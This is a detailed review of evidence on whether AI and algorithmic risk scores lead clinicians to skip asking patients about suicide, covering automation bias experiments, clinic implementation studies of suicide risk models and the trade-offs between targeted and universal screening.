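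The physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three guesses in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant also took 10.7% longer on average, which suggests that AI output on the screen doesn't always cut an interview short. But the assistant suggested further questions and updated its list as the patient talked, whereas the green label gave a single result before the session began.

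Cusacovich and colleagues reported the diagnoses and the length of the consultations, but did not set out to count the physicians' questions. They had transcripts, so a count should be possible, and it would be more relevant to suicide screening than diagnostic accuracy. The study's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Time pressure

A clinician with ten minutes left may use the score to decide which questions to skip. A question about suicide is an obvious one to skip, since a "yes" could take more time than the session has left.

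Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathology experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Wrong advice overturned correct judgments equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 estimates each. But in these cases the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. The weight of the AI's estimate also rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown.

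A countdown does not closely reproduce the pressure of a full appointment list, as the researchers acknowledge, and other studies disagree about whether pressure makes people rely more or less on automated advice. Van Zyl cites reviews that found more automation bias under time pressure, while *SimClinician* cites research in which physicians under strain were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice.

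Clinicians who are running late may ask every patient fewer questions, whether or not they see a score. To show that seeing the score further reduces suicide screening, a service would have to find that shorter sessions reduce screening more among patients with low scores than among similar patients whose clinicians saw no score. An equal reduction in both groups would mean that scheduling explains the reduction.

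### A sense that responsibility has passed to the system

A clinician may know that the score doesn't measure suicide risk and that nobody has asked the patient about suicide, yet still feel that the system would have warned her if something were wrong. Van Zyl argues that in both omission and commission errors, the psychologist inappropriately transfers responsibility to the algorithm.

If this explanation is right, clinicians are likely to skip the question about suicide most often in services that promise to alert them to danger, and to ask it more often once the service makes clear that asking is their job. If they skip it just as often where the software never sends alerts, the explanation loses much of its support.

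The evidence is thin. Van Zyl's most concrete example comes from endoscopy, where the rate at which physicians working without AI detected a type of bowel growth fell from 28% to 22% after a period of extensive AI use. The drop may reflect reduced skill or vigilance, but it doesn't show who the physicians thought was responsible for finding the growths.

### Why an unasked question hides the error

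All six mechanisms end with the clinician moving on to the next topic because no warning appeared, so the error is mainly one of omission.

Clinicians are more likely to notice a falsely high score than a falsely low one. After a high score, the clinician asks about suicide, and if the patient denies suicidal thoughts, she has a reason to doubt the score, although some patients deny thoughts they do have. After a low score, she doesn't ask, so the patient gives no answer that could contradict it. Her notes then record a conversation about sleep and work, which is consistent with the low score.

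A clinician who doesn't ask unflagged patients about suicide won't necessarily learn from experience that she should. In the worked example of a suicide risk model, an attempt followed only about 1 in 170 unflagged visits within 90 days. She could therefore skip the question in dozens of sessions without any apparent harm, and she might never hear about an attempt that did follow. Each uneventful case could make her more confident in the score and in her habit of not asking. The error may become visible only if the patient raises the subject, another form or clinician asks, or somebody compares the scores with later events.

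The experiments on automation bias are difficult to apply directly to suicide screening. A pathologist who receives wrong advice can still check it against the tissue image. For suicidal thoughts, the closest equivalent is the patient's answer, which the clinician gets only by asking.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM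 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians who received only error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed recommendations in three of the six cases. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the reasoning scores cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, their scores would differ by about 23 points on the other three.

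The trial compared flawed advice with good advice, so some of the gap may come from the good advice helping the control group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved the participants' decisions, and incorrect advice reduced their accuracy to below the baseline.

The largest effects come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

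| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The initial run of correct suggestions resembles what clinicians probably see in telehealth, where most patients with a low score turn out to be fine. But the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, and their error rate of 12 in 40 may be quite different from a real product's.

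Clinicians can doubt AI advice and still follow it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject AI recommendations for 21 short cases each. The recommendations were wrong in 11 of the cases, and participants learned after each case whether the advice had been correct. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), although they trusted them less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. A telehealth clinician may likewise feel uneasy about a green label and still not ask about suicide.

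Choudhury and colleagues describe their study as a pilot. They recruited participants through a paid online panel, did not check their credentials, and had no group that worked without AI.

These experiments mostly tested commission errors, in which participants accepted a wrong answer. They are good evidence that seeing an answer can change a clinician's own answer, but only indirect evidence that a low score makes clinicians ask fewer questions.

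### Evidence from mental health

*SimClinician* is closer in subject because it covers ratings of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, but its clinicians were simulated. The researchers used 276 recorded interviews to generate 480,000 decisions by "synthetic psychologists", their term for programs that accept, raise or lower the AI's rating, or defer the decision.

The main finding is that requiring an extra confirmation click to override the AI raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points. The researchers had largely built this result into the rules, one of which turns an override into an acceptance if the program's probability of choosing that override falls below a set limit. The share of ratings accepted also depended on the policy they had given the program, with about 94% accepted under a "safety" policy and 39% under one that avoided escalation.

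The testbed may be useful for finding faults in a dashboard before real clinicians use it. It also suggests the reasonable hypothesis that clinicians will disagree with a score less often if disagreeing takes more effort. But it provides no evidence of how psychologists behave. The programs worked from finished interviews and could not ask the patient anything, so the study could not have detected a missing question about suicide.

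An October 2026 search found no experiments in which mental health professionals saw an algorithm's suicide or depression rating, though a single search could easily have missed one. Related research looks at how to introduce such tools. Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice*, held focus groups with hospital providers. Haroz, Grubin and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Clinical Decision Support Tool That Leverages Machine Learning*, worked with nine Native American case managers and supervisors to design a decision tool for suicide prevention. Studies like these can show what staff want from a score and what worries them about it, but not whether they ask different questions after seeing one.

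### Clinicians who distrust or ignore the algorithm

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. There is considerable evidence that clinicians often ignore algorithms, and if they ignore depression-risk scores, the scores can't displace much screening.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives their scores as 76% with the model and 74% with conventional resources only. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. The physicians apparently left much of its good advice unused.

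The pathology experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 estimates, and Rosbach and colleagues concluded that automation bias was not the main bias in their study. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. In the Spanish simulation, when the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations where they could see the suggestion and 38.8% where they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 13 physicians, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

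Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that the wider research is contradictory. Some studies report automation bias and others report little or none, and they disagree even about experts working in their own field. Ziadeh and Knoche write that nobody yet understands why overloaded users sometimes rely on the AI to save effort and sometimes avoid it because it adds to their work. They also note that experts depend less on explanations of individual recommendations because they can often decide from the raw data.

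Experience may offer less protection in suicide screening. An experienced radiologist can overrule a wrong suggestion because she can see the mammogram, but an experienced therapist who hasn't asked about suicide lacks the most important data. Her experience would help more if it had given her the habit of asking every patient, whatever the score. If most clinicians have that habit, the score will displace very little screening.

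Clinicians may also distrust scores selectively, dismissing high ones as false alarms but accepting low ones because a low score lets them carry on with the session as planned. None of these experiments tested this, but a service could look for it by comparing how often its clinicians override high and low scores.

A clinician who distrusts the green label still needs to ask about suicidal thoughts, because relying on a general impression of the patient is no safer than relying on the score. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a 2019 meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of future self-harm had a sensitivity of only 31%.

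### Telehealth features: evidence and conjecture

A clinician may lean on a score because her view of the patient is limited. On a video call she may see only his face, and on the phone she can't see him at all. Van Zyl also argues that psychologists who divide their attention between the client, the screen and AI prompts may miss emotional signals. The Spanish physicians worked remotely by voice alone both with and without the assistant, so the comparison can't show whether distance made them rely on it more. A limited view could also have the opposite effect, if a clinician who knows she can see less asks more direct questions, but both effects are conjecture for now.

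The pathology experiment provides some indirect evidence that short visits may make clinicians rely more on the score. Its countdown increased the weight participants gave to the AI's estimate, but not the number of overturned judgments. None of the experiments described here compared short and long sessions with patients.

Patients commonly complete forms beforehand, as Brightside's intake shows, so the clinician can see a score before she speaks to the patient. The experiments support the general idea that advice on the screen influences judgment. It is still a guess that a completed form makes clinicians believe somebody has already asked about suicide.

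## What happened when clinics put risk scores into visits

Two US health systems have put suicide risk models into ordinary visits and counted how often clinicians then assessed suicide risk. Both systems showed a warning for high-risk patients and nothing for the rest, so neither tested a reassuring label like the green box in the invented session. But unlike participants in most experiments on automation bias, these clinicians had real patients and full schedules, and they could choose not to ask about suicide.

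### A flag on the schedule in Washington State

*Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care* (Richards, Yarborough and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot at a Kaiser Permanente Washington mental health clinic. Patients aged 13 or over already received the PHQ-9 before every visit, and if they answered 2 or 3 on question 9, the electronic record prompted the clinician to complete the C-SSRS. The clinic then added the suicide risk model that Simon and colleagues published in 2018. If a patient's estimated risk of a suicide attempt in the next 90 days was at least 3%, a flag appeared on the clinician's schedule. The clinic wanted clinicians to complete the C-SSRS with every flagged patient, whatever the answer to question 9, and gave clinicians a script to make the extra questions seem routine.

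Between December 2019 and mid-March 2020, the clinic had 4,789 encounters with 1,939 patients. The model flagged 161 of the encounters.

| Answer to question 9 | Flagged encounters | C-SSRS completed | Prompts for the C-SSRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 57 | 54 (95%) | Existing prompt and new flag |
| 0 or 1 | 75 | 10 (13%) | New flag only |
| No PHQ-9 | 29 | 1 (3%) | New flag only |

The existing prompt covered the patients in the first row, so the flag may have added nothing there. In the other two rows, the flag was the only prompt, and clinicians completed the C-SSRS in 11 of 104 encounters. Richards and colleagues concluded that the flag was simple and inexpensive to introduce but not effective.

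One possible reason is that the questionnaire reassured the clinicians. In the 75 encounters in the second row, the model estimated a high risk, but the patient had reported suicidal thoughts on several days at most. Such a disagreement between a score, the questionnaire answers and what the patient says in the session is called discordance. A clinician who trusted the form over the flag would have seen little need for the C-SSRS. In *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*, which describes a later trial, Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues (2025) note that the usual workflow may end when a patient denies suicidal thoughts on question 9 or misses the PHQ-9. They intend a flag to override this.

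The 29 encounters without a PHQ-9 don't fit that explanation well. Those patients had given no reassuring answer, so their clinicians had more reason to complete the C-SSRS, yet only one did. With so few encounters, the difference between 3% and 13% may be due to chance. But a simpler explanation for all three rows is that clinicians completed the C-SSRS when the familiar prompt appeared and seldom did otherwise.

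Some clinicians may never have seen the flag. Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, interviewed staff from the pilot and learned that clinicians had to turn the flag on by hand. Several needed clearer instructions, and some had never turned it on. Nobody reported how many of the 104 encounters this affected, so the low completion rate can't show how clinicians weigh a flag against a reassuring answer.

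Richards and colleagues also did not report how often clinicians completed the C-SSRS with similar patients before the pilot introduced the flag, so 13% could be an improvement, a decline or no change. Clinics also miss screenings when they use no risk score. According to *Zero Suicide Model Implementation and Suicide Attempt Rates*, 27% of about 4.7 million outpatient mental health visits in 2019 did not include a suicide screening, and 23% of the people who screened positive did not receive a risk assessment.

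Finally, the pilot counted completed C-SSRS forms, so a clinician who asked about suicide in her own words without completing the form would count as not having assessed the patient. The patients in the second row had answered question 9, so the clinic had at least asked them about thoughts of death or self-harm. The 28 encounters with neither a PHQ-9 nor a C-SSRS are closer to the invented session, because the figures don't show that anyone asked.

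### Flagged patients with mild depression, and unflagged patients with suicidal thoughts

Of the 161 flagged encounters, 2 had a depression score in the minimal range, 24 had one in the mild range, and 30 had no score. A dashboard that showed only depression severity would therefore have put a reassuring label on about a fifth of the flagged encounters that had a score. For each of these, the model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt at 3% or more, at least three times the average in the worked example. Richards and colleagues did not break down C-SSRS completion by depression severity, so it's unclear how many of these 26 encounters included it.

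Much more often, the model did not flag patients who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks. In 405 of the 4,628 unflagged encounters, the patient had answered 2 or 3 on question 9, meaning they had such thoughts on more than half the days. In another 734, the answer was 1. Together, these made up about a quarter of unflagged encounters. The model flagged only 57 of the 462 encounters in which the patient had answered 2 or 3, or about 12%.

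The model's task is to predict suicide attempts, not suicidal thoughts, so this doesn't mean it failed. But a clinician who assumed that unflagged patients had no suicidal thoughts would often have been wrong. The Washington clinic had some protection against that mistake because it kept question 9 and the existing prompt. A service that dropped both when it introduced a model would have lost the patients' own reports in those 1,139 encounters.

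### The randomised trial in Vanderbilt's neurology clinics

In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025), Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues tested two ways of displaying a high VSAIL score. They chose neurology clinics because some neurological conditions carry a higher risk of suicide and not all of these clinics screened every patient. From August 2022 to February 2023, the model scored patients as they checked in at the clinic or for a telehealth visit. If the estimated 30-day risk was 2% or more, the software randomly assigned the visit to one of the two displays.

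The first was an interruptive alert, a pop-up that the clinician had to respond to or dismiss. The second was a passive display, which added the words "elevated suicide risk score" to the panel summarising the patient's record. Clinicians could hover over those words to see the same window as in the pop-up and respond in the same way, or they could ignore them.

The model scored 596 of 7,732 encounters at or above the threshold. The 71 clinicians who saw these patients were mostly doctors, with five psychologists. Walsh and colleagues also reviewed notes for patients with similar estimated risk in the same clinics a year earlier, before either display existed.

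| | Interruptive alert | Passive display | A year earlier, no display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | No data |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

After adjusting for differences between clinicians, Walsh and colleagues estimated that the odds of choosing to screen were 17.7 times as high with the interruptive alert as with the other display (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8). The estimate is imprecise, but even the lower end of the interval is a substantial effect. Because the displays were assigned at random, the alert very likely caused the difference.

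Clinicians chose to screen by clicking in the alert window, which is weaker evidence of screening than a conversation with the patient. In 58 of the 121 encounters in which they chose to screen, the notes contained no assessment. Some clinicians probably screened the patient and didn't write it down, while others may have clicked to get rid of the window. Even with the alert, clinicians recorded no decision to screen for most high-risk patients.

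The model did make the extra work manageable. In their preprint of the trial, *Randomized Controlled Comparative Effectiveness Trial of Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues estimate that screening everyone in these clinics would have produced about 60 prompts a day, compared with 4 to 6 using the model. A clinic that can't screen all its patients could reasonably choose to screen only those the model flags.

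The trial can't show whether the extra screening prevented harm. Vanderbilt recorded no suicidal thoughts, attempts or psychiatric admissions among the 561 patients in the following 30 days. Their average estimated risk was just over 3%, which would imply about 19 suicide attempts. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk in neurology clinics, or Vanderbilt's records missed attempts that other hospitals treated, or both.

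### Whether the passive display reduced screening

Clinicians documented an assessment in 4% of encounters with the passive display, compared with 8% the year before. At the earlier rate, they would have documented about 24 assessments in the 307 encounters instead of 11. If the display caused the fall, it displaced screening in a real clinic, even though it showed a warning rather than a reassurance.

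The software randomised encounters rather than clinicians, so the same neurologist could get a pop-up for one patient and only the passive display for the next. One plausible explanation is that neurologists came to expect a pop-up whenever a patient was at risk, so they had little reason to look at the passive display and attached no significance to it.

But the trial never randomised anyone to have no display, so changes in staff, patients or note-taking between the two winters could explain the gap. The number of encounters with similar-risk patients also fell from 832 to 596 over periods of equal length, which suggests that the clinics' patients or workload differed somewhat. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large, but that doesn't rule out these other explanations.

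The researchers may also have counted assessments differently in the two periods. During the trial, two reviewers read the notes for every encounter and recorded the phrases that showed an assessment, such as a statement that the patient denied suicidal ideation. The researchers then used those phrases to analyse the notes from the earlier year. If they relied on the phrases alone, they could have counted stock sentences that a reviewer would have rejected, or missed assessments that clinicians had worded differently. The first error would raise the earlier rate and the second would lower it, so it's hard to know whether the comparison overstates or understates the difference between the periods.

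A more serious problem is that the totals may leave out assessments by clinicians who asked about suicide without using the alert. Walsh and colleagues report 63 and 11 documented assessments in the two groups, and they give the same figures for assessments by clinicians who had clicked to screen. If the totals are complete, no clinician documented an assessment without first clicking. That would be surprising, because clinicians documented assessments in 8% of similar encounters a year earlier, when there was no alert. If the totals are incomplete, the 4% is too low and the apparent fall could disappear.

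Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have assessed some patients regardless of the display. They mention the passive group's low figure only to argue that being in a trial didn't make clinicians screen more. To support this, they compare two different measures, the 4% who clicked to screen and the earlier rate of documented assessments. The comparison is too weak to establish displacement, but it's a good reason to include a group with no display in the next trial.

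The trial did not study patients below the 2% threshold, who accounted for 7,136 encounters, or 92% of the total. In these encounters, a clinician might have treated the absence of a warning as reassurance. If the neurologists asked these patients about suicide less often once the alerts began, the trial would not have detected the change. These clinics may have had little screening to displace, since they documented it for only 8% of their higher-risk patients. Screening could fall further in a mental health service that normally asks every patient about suicide.

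It is also unclear what the passive display's weak effect means for a green label. Clinicians might ignore a label in a side panel as they ignored the warning, in which case it couldn't mislead them. But clinicians who ignore a warning and clinicians who rely on a reassuring label both fail to ask about suicide, so a count of screenings alone can't distinguish between them.

### When patients completed the PHQ-9 online before the visit

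Sattler, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Versus Synchronous Screening for Depression and Suicidality*, found that clinicians in 33 primary care clinics in Northern California followed up more often after online screening forms than after forms completed in the clinic. If a form completed beforehand made clinicians think that somebody had already dealt with suicide, they should have followed up less often after the online forms.

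The clinics sent patients a depression questionnaire up to three days before a scheduled visit, and staff asked those who hadn't completed it to do so at the visit. Patients completed about 184,700 questionnaires between November 2020 and May 2021. The study covers the 1,683 patients who answered 1 or more on question 9. Among those with data on follow-up, clinicians completed the C-SSRS with 613 of 739 patients (82.9%) who had answered online and 558 of 834 (66.9%) who had answered at the clinic. The odds of a completed C-SSRS were 2.41 times as high after an online form (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 3.06).

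This is fairly good evidence against the idea that any form arriving before the visit reduces direct questioning. Sattler and colleagues suggest that advance notice helped clinicians make time for the subject. A worrying answer triggered an immediate high-priority alert to the clinician, whereas clinicians who learned of the answer during the visit had to fit it in among the problems the patient had come about.

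The result doesn't extend to low depression-risk scores. Every patient in the study had reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire, and an alert notified the clinician. A low score arrives just as early as that alert but gives the clinician no reason to make time for a question about suicide. The study excluded the roughly 99% of completed questionnaires in which patients did not report suicidal thoughts, so it can't show whether a reassuring questionnaire made clinicians less likely to ask.

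Patients with telehealth visits were much more likely to answer online than those with office visits, and patients who answered online had slightly higher average depression scores (16.4 compared with 15.6). Sattler and colleagues did not adjust for these differences, which may explain some of the gap in C-SSRS completion.

They also found fewer referrals to psychiatry after online forms, and they think clinicians with advance notice managed more of the problem themselves. This finding may be unreliable because the published referral counts add up to about 600 patients, while the sample had only 456.

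A comparison with Washington suggests that follow-up depends heavily on which answers trigger a prompt, though the clinics differed in many other ways. In California, any answer above 0 on question 9 triggered the alert, and about three-quarters of patients completed the C-SSRS, most of whom had answered "several days". In the Washington pilot, that answer did not trigger the existing prompt. The second row shows ten completed forms, so at most a fifth of the 50 flagged patients who had answered "several days" completed the C-SSRS.

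In the California programme, a low depression score could also cause a suicide question to be skipped without a clinician's involvement. Patients already diagnosed with depression received the full PHQ-9. The others started with the PHQ-2, a two-question version, and received the remaining questions only if their answers suggested depression. A patient with suicidal thoughts who scored low on the PHQ-2 would not have reached question 9, the suicide question. Sattler and colleagues did not study these patients, and it's unclear whether the clinics had asked them about suicide before the programme began.

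### What clinicians and administrators reported

Yarborough and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians and 10 administrators in 2020. Some worked at Kaiser Permanente Washington, and others at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, which was considering a model but had not yet introduced one. The rest worked at HealthPartners, a health system and insurer in Minnesota and Wisconsin, where case managers phoned members the same model had placed in the top 2.5% for risk.

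HealthPartners is the clearest example of a risk score leading staff to ask directly about suicide. Before the pilot, its case managers had not done structured suicide risk assessments and had no experience with the C-SSRS. The organisation built the scale into their software and trained them several times. One case manager said they had perhaps not asked some members directly about suicidal thoughts in the past, and that "sometimes their answers surprised me". The case manager also found that most members accepted the question more easily than expected. This is one person's account, and the interviews can't show how many more members were asked directly because of the programme.

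Several Washington clinicians were surprised by which patients were and weren't flagged. One had mixed feelings about the model because some patients with many previous hospital stays or suicide attempts had no flag. This is the reverse of automation bias, since the missing flag made the clinician doubt the model rather than the patient's risk. But this clinician knew the patients' histories, and a telehealth clinician meeting a patient for the first time has much less to compare the score with.

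Washington clinicians said the C-SSRS was easy to use, but that completing it, documenting it and arranging further care took time away from the problems patients wanted to discuss. A leader at Kaiser Permanente Northwest described clinicians who resisted making a safety plan for patients whose past behaviour put them at moderate risk on the C-SSRS, objecting that this was not why the patient had come. The clinician in the invented session could have thought the same about a man who wanted help with sleep and problems with his manager.

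Clinicians also worried about being sued for failing to act on a flag, or for acting too slowly, and they regarded a flag differently from risk information in ordinary notes or questionnaires. A low score might then feel like legal protection and give them another reason not to ask about suicide. This is conjecture, because the interview topics Yarborough and colleagues list include alert fatigue and the burden of follow-up, but not whether clinicians asked unflagged patients fewer questions.

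Too many alerts can make each one less effective. A HealthPartners case manager described losing track of how many algorithms were running. Others complained that the same members appeared on the list week after week, though nothing had changed since the last call. HealthPartners eventually let case managers decide whether to repeat the C-SSRS with members who had recently completed it. That was a sensible response to the complaints, but it meant a repeated high score no longer guaranteed that a case manager would ask the member directly about suicide again.

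### What patients reported

The same team interviewed 62 patients at the three health systems for *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022). Their first reactions to using health records to estimate suicide risk were positive for 42 patients, ambivalent for 12 and unsupportive for 8. Patients in the two pilots did not know that a model had flagged them, so the interviewers could ask about recent conversations about suicide but not about being flagged.

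These interviews offer little reason to avoid asking about suicide to spare a patient's feelings. At Kaiser Permanente Washington, 16 of 20 patients said they usually completed depression questionnaires and expected to talk about suicide risk during mental health visits. Very few patients in the two pilots felt anxious about the conversation, and none said it had harmed their relationship with the clinician or case manager. But 13 of the 62 worried that raising the subject could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Yarborough and colleagues cite a research review that found asking about suicide doesn't appear to increase suicidal thoughts and may reduce them.

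Another group of 13 patients, only one of whom was also in the first, feared that a high score could lead to coercive treatment or legal trouble. Some had been hospitalized involuntarily or had police come to their homes. Such fears could lead patients to hide suicidal thoughts from a questionnaire or a clinician, and one patient said people might withhold information for fear of going to hospital.

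Patients strongly preferred to have the conversation with a mental health professional they knew who was trained in suicide risk. A first telehealth session can offer the training but usually not the existing relationship. The interviews may make direct questions seem more acceptable than they are elsewhere. Two of the three health systems already had strong suicide prevention programmes, so their patients were used to the subject. In addition, 84 of the 146 people invited did not take part.

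### The studies side by side

| Study | What clinicians saw | Who was studied | Effect on direct questioning | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and colleagues, Washington pilot | A flag on the schedule if estimated risk was at least 3%, plus an existing prompt for 2 or 3 on question 9 | 161 flagged encounters at one mental health clinic | C-SSRS completed in 54 of 57 encounters covered by both prompts, but in 11 of 104 covered by the flag alone | Rates before the flag, rates in unflagged encounters, and questions asked without the form |
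| Walsh and colleagues, Vanderbilt trial | An interruptive alert or a passive display if estimated risk was at least 2% | 596 high-risk encounters in neurology clinics | Clinicians chose to screen in 42% with the alert and 4% with the passive display | Patients below the threshold, and a randomised group with no display |
| Sattler and colleagues, online PHQ-9 | A high-priority alert before the visit, or an answer given at the clinic | 1,683 primary care patients with a positive answer to question 9 | C-SSRS completed with 82.9% after online forms and 66.9% after clinic forms | Patients with reassuring answers, including those who never reached question 9 |
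| Yarborough and colleagues, staff interviews | Flags in Washington, lists of high-risk members at HealthPartners, no model yet at Kaiser Permanente Northwest | 30 clinicians and 10 administrators | One case manager described asking directly where she or he might not have before | How often staff asked, and whether they asked unflagged patients less |
| Yarborough and colleagues, patient interviews | The same flags and lists, which patients did not know about | 62 patients | Most patients in the pilots accepted questions about suicide | Patients' reactions to a known score, and what they would tell an unfamiliar telehealth clinician |

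## Deciding which patients are asked

The clinicians in Washington and at Vanderbilt could choose whether to act on a warning. Before any clinician sees a score, a service decides which patients its staff should ask about suicide. It can ask everyone, ask only the patients the score flags, or ask everyone and use the score to decide who gets extra follow-up.

| Policy | Whom staff ask about suicide | What a high score adds | What a low score removes |
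|---|---|---|---|
| Universal screening | Every patient | Nothing | Nothing |
| Targeted screening | Patients whom the score flags | The suicide questions | The suicide questions |
| Universal screening with added follow-up | Every patient | A fuller assessment, a phone call or a safety plan | Nothing |

Under targeted screening, staff ask only flagged patients about suicide. If the service in the invented session had this policy, the man's clinician might not ask him even if she had no automation bias, because the protocol wouldn't tell her to. Training her to question the green label or showing it after the session would do little good. In the worked example, staff would skip the question at more than half of the visits that preceded a suicide attempt.

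A service can adopt targeted screening without realising it if it uses a depression score to decide which patients to ask about suicide. The California clinics that began with the two-question PHQ-2 screened some patients this way, since those with low scores never reached question 9. A service does the same if it uses the PHQ-8 and tells clinicians to complete the C-SSRS only when the total is moderate or higher.

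### The case for targeting

Targeting makes most sense where staff now ask almost nobody. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that reviews the evidence for preventive care, cites a finding that only 36% of US primary care clinicians discussed suicide with patients who had symptoms of major depression or an adjustment disorder, or who wanted antidepressants (*Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults*, 2023). A clinic that rarely asks could use a risk model to ask only flagged patients and still ask more people than before. HealthPartners did something similar when its case managers began using the C-SSRS with high-risk members.

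Staff time is also limited, which is why the small number of prompts mattered in Vanderbilt's neurology clinics. A neurologist might make time for five conversations about suicide a day but dismiss sixty pop-ups without reading them. If so, a policy of screening fewer patients could lead to more of these conversations.

False positives are another reason to limit screening. A patient with passing thoughts of death and no intention of acting on them may get a referral he doesn't need. The USPSTF lists unnecessary treatment, labelling, anxiety and stigma among the possible harms, although it says the evidence on harms is limited. Follow-up also uses appointments that patients in greater danger may need.

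These arguments depend on how many patients the service asked about suicide before it used the scores. If a clinic asked 2% of its patients and now asks the 5% with the highest scores, its screening has probably improved. If a telehealth service gave every patient the full PHQ-9 and now asks only the top 5% about suicide, it has dropped most of its screening, even though it follows the same protocol as the clinic. Mental health services are more likely to resemble the second case.

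### The case for asking everyone

Universal screening can reach patients whom a model misses, and many people who die by suicide have little in their records that a model could use to identify them. According to USPSTF, 83% of them had seen a primary care clinician in the previous year, but only 24% had a mental health diagnosis in their records in the month before they died. Simon and colleagues' primary care model scored only visits with such a diagnosis, so a clinic that relied on it would never calculate a score for many of these patients.

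Parkland Health, a large public health system in Dallas, introduced universal suicide screening in February 2015. Psychiatric News' *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (2026) summarises a study by Childs and colleagues of 5.2 million encounters in Parkland's clinics, wards and emergency departments over the five years before the change and the five years after. Staff identified suicide risk in 0.7% of encounters before the change and 3.5% afterwards. In outpatient settings, the rate rose from 0.04% to 1.6%.

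A large rise was almost inevitable, because staff who ask more people will record more positive answers. But the size of the outpatient increase suggests that Parkland's clinics had been missing nearly all the patients who would have disclosed suicidal thoughts if asked. The relative increase was greatest among older adults, Black patients, people who were divorced, separated or widowed, and those who paid for their own care or relied on charity. Staff still identified risk in less than 1% of encounters with Spanish-speaking patients, perhaps because language or cultural barriers made it harder for them to answer freely.

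Some of the increase may have other causes. The study counted encounters, so patients who came often could be counted many times. Another psychiatric facility in the area closed in 2018, which sent more psychiatric patients to Parkland. The study also had no group in which a model chose whom to ask, so it can't show how many of the newly identified patients a good model would have found.

The reported results cover only the identification of patients at risk, so they don't show whether fewer patients attempted suicide or died. USPSTF notes that suicide prevention programmes have generally been no more effective than usual care in studies. If that is true of the help a clinic offers, finding more patients may not save many lives. Universal screening still gives the clinician information that she can't get from a low score, but its value depends heavily on the care patients then receive.

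Staff time depends more on follow-up than on the questions. If the screener takes one minute and each additional patient identified needs a half-hour assessment, 10,000 encounters at Parkland's rates would require about 167 hours of screening and 140 hours of extra assessments, or just under two minutes per encounter. In the Washington mental health clinic, patients reported thoughts of death or self-harm at about a quarter of encounters. A half-hour assessment for each would take around 1,250 hours per 10,000 encounters, which few services could staff. The C-SSRS can reduce this time by distinguishing a wish not to wake up from an intention to act, so that only some patients need the full assessment.

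### Asking everyone and adding follow-up

A service that asks every patient about suicide can still use a risk model to choose who gets a phone call, a longer assessment or a second conversation after saying "no". A patient whom the model wrongly rates as low risk misses the additional help but is still asked. Vanderbilt's results support this approach, since combining the model with direct questions worked better than using either alone.

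REACH VET, an outreach programme run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, uses a model in this additive way. The model identifies the 0.1% of veterans at highest risk, and staff respond with safety planning, closer monitoring and better coordination of care. Psychiatric Times' *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?* reports a 5% fall in documented suicide attempts, adjusted for differences between the groups compared.

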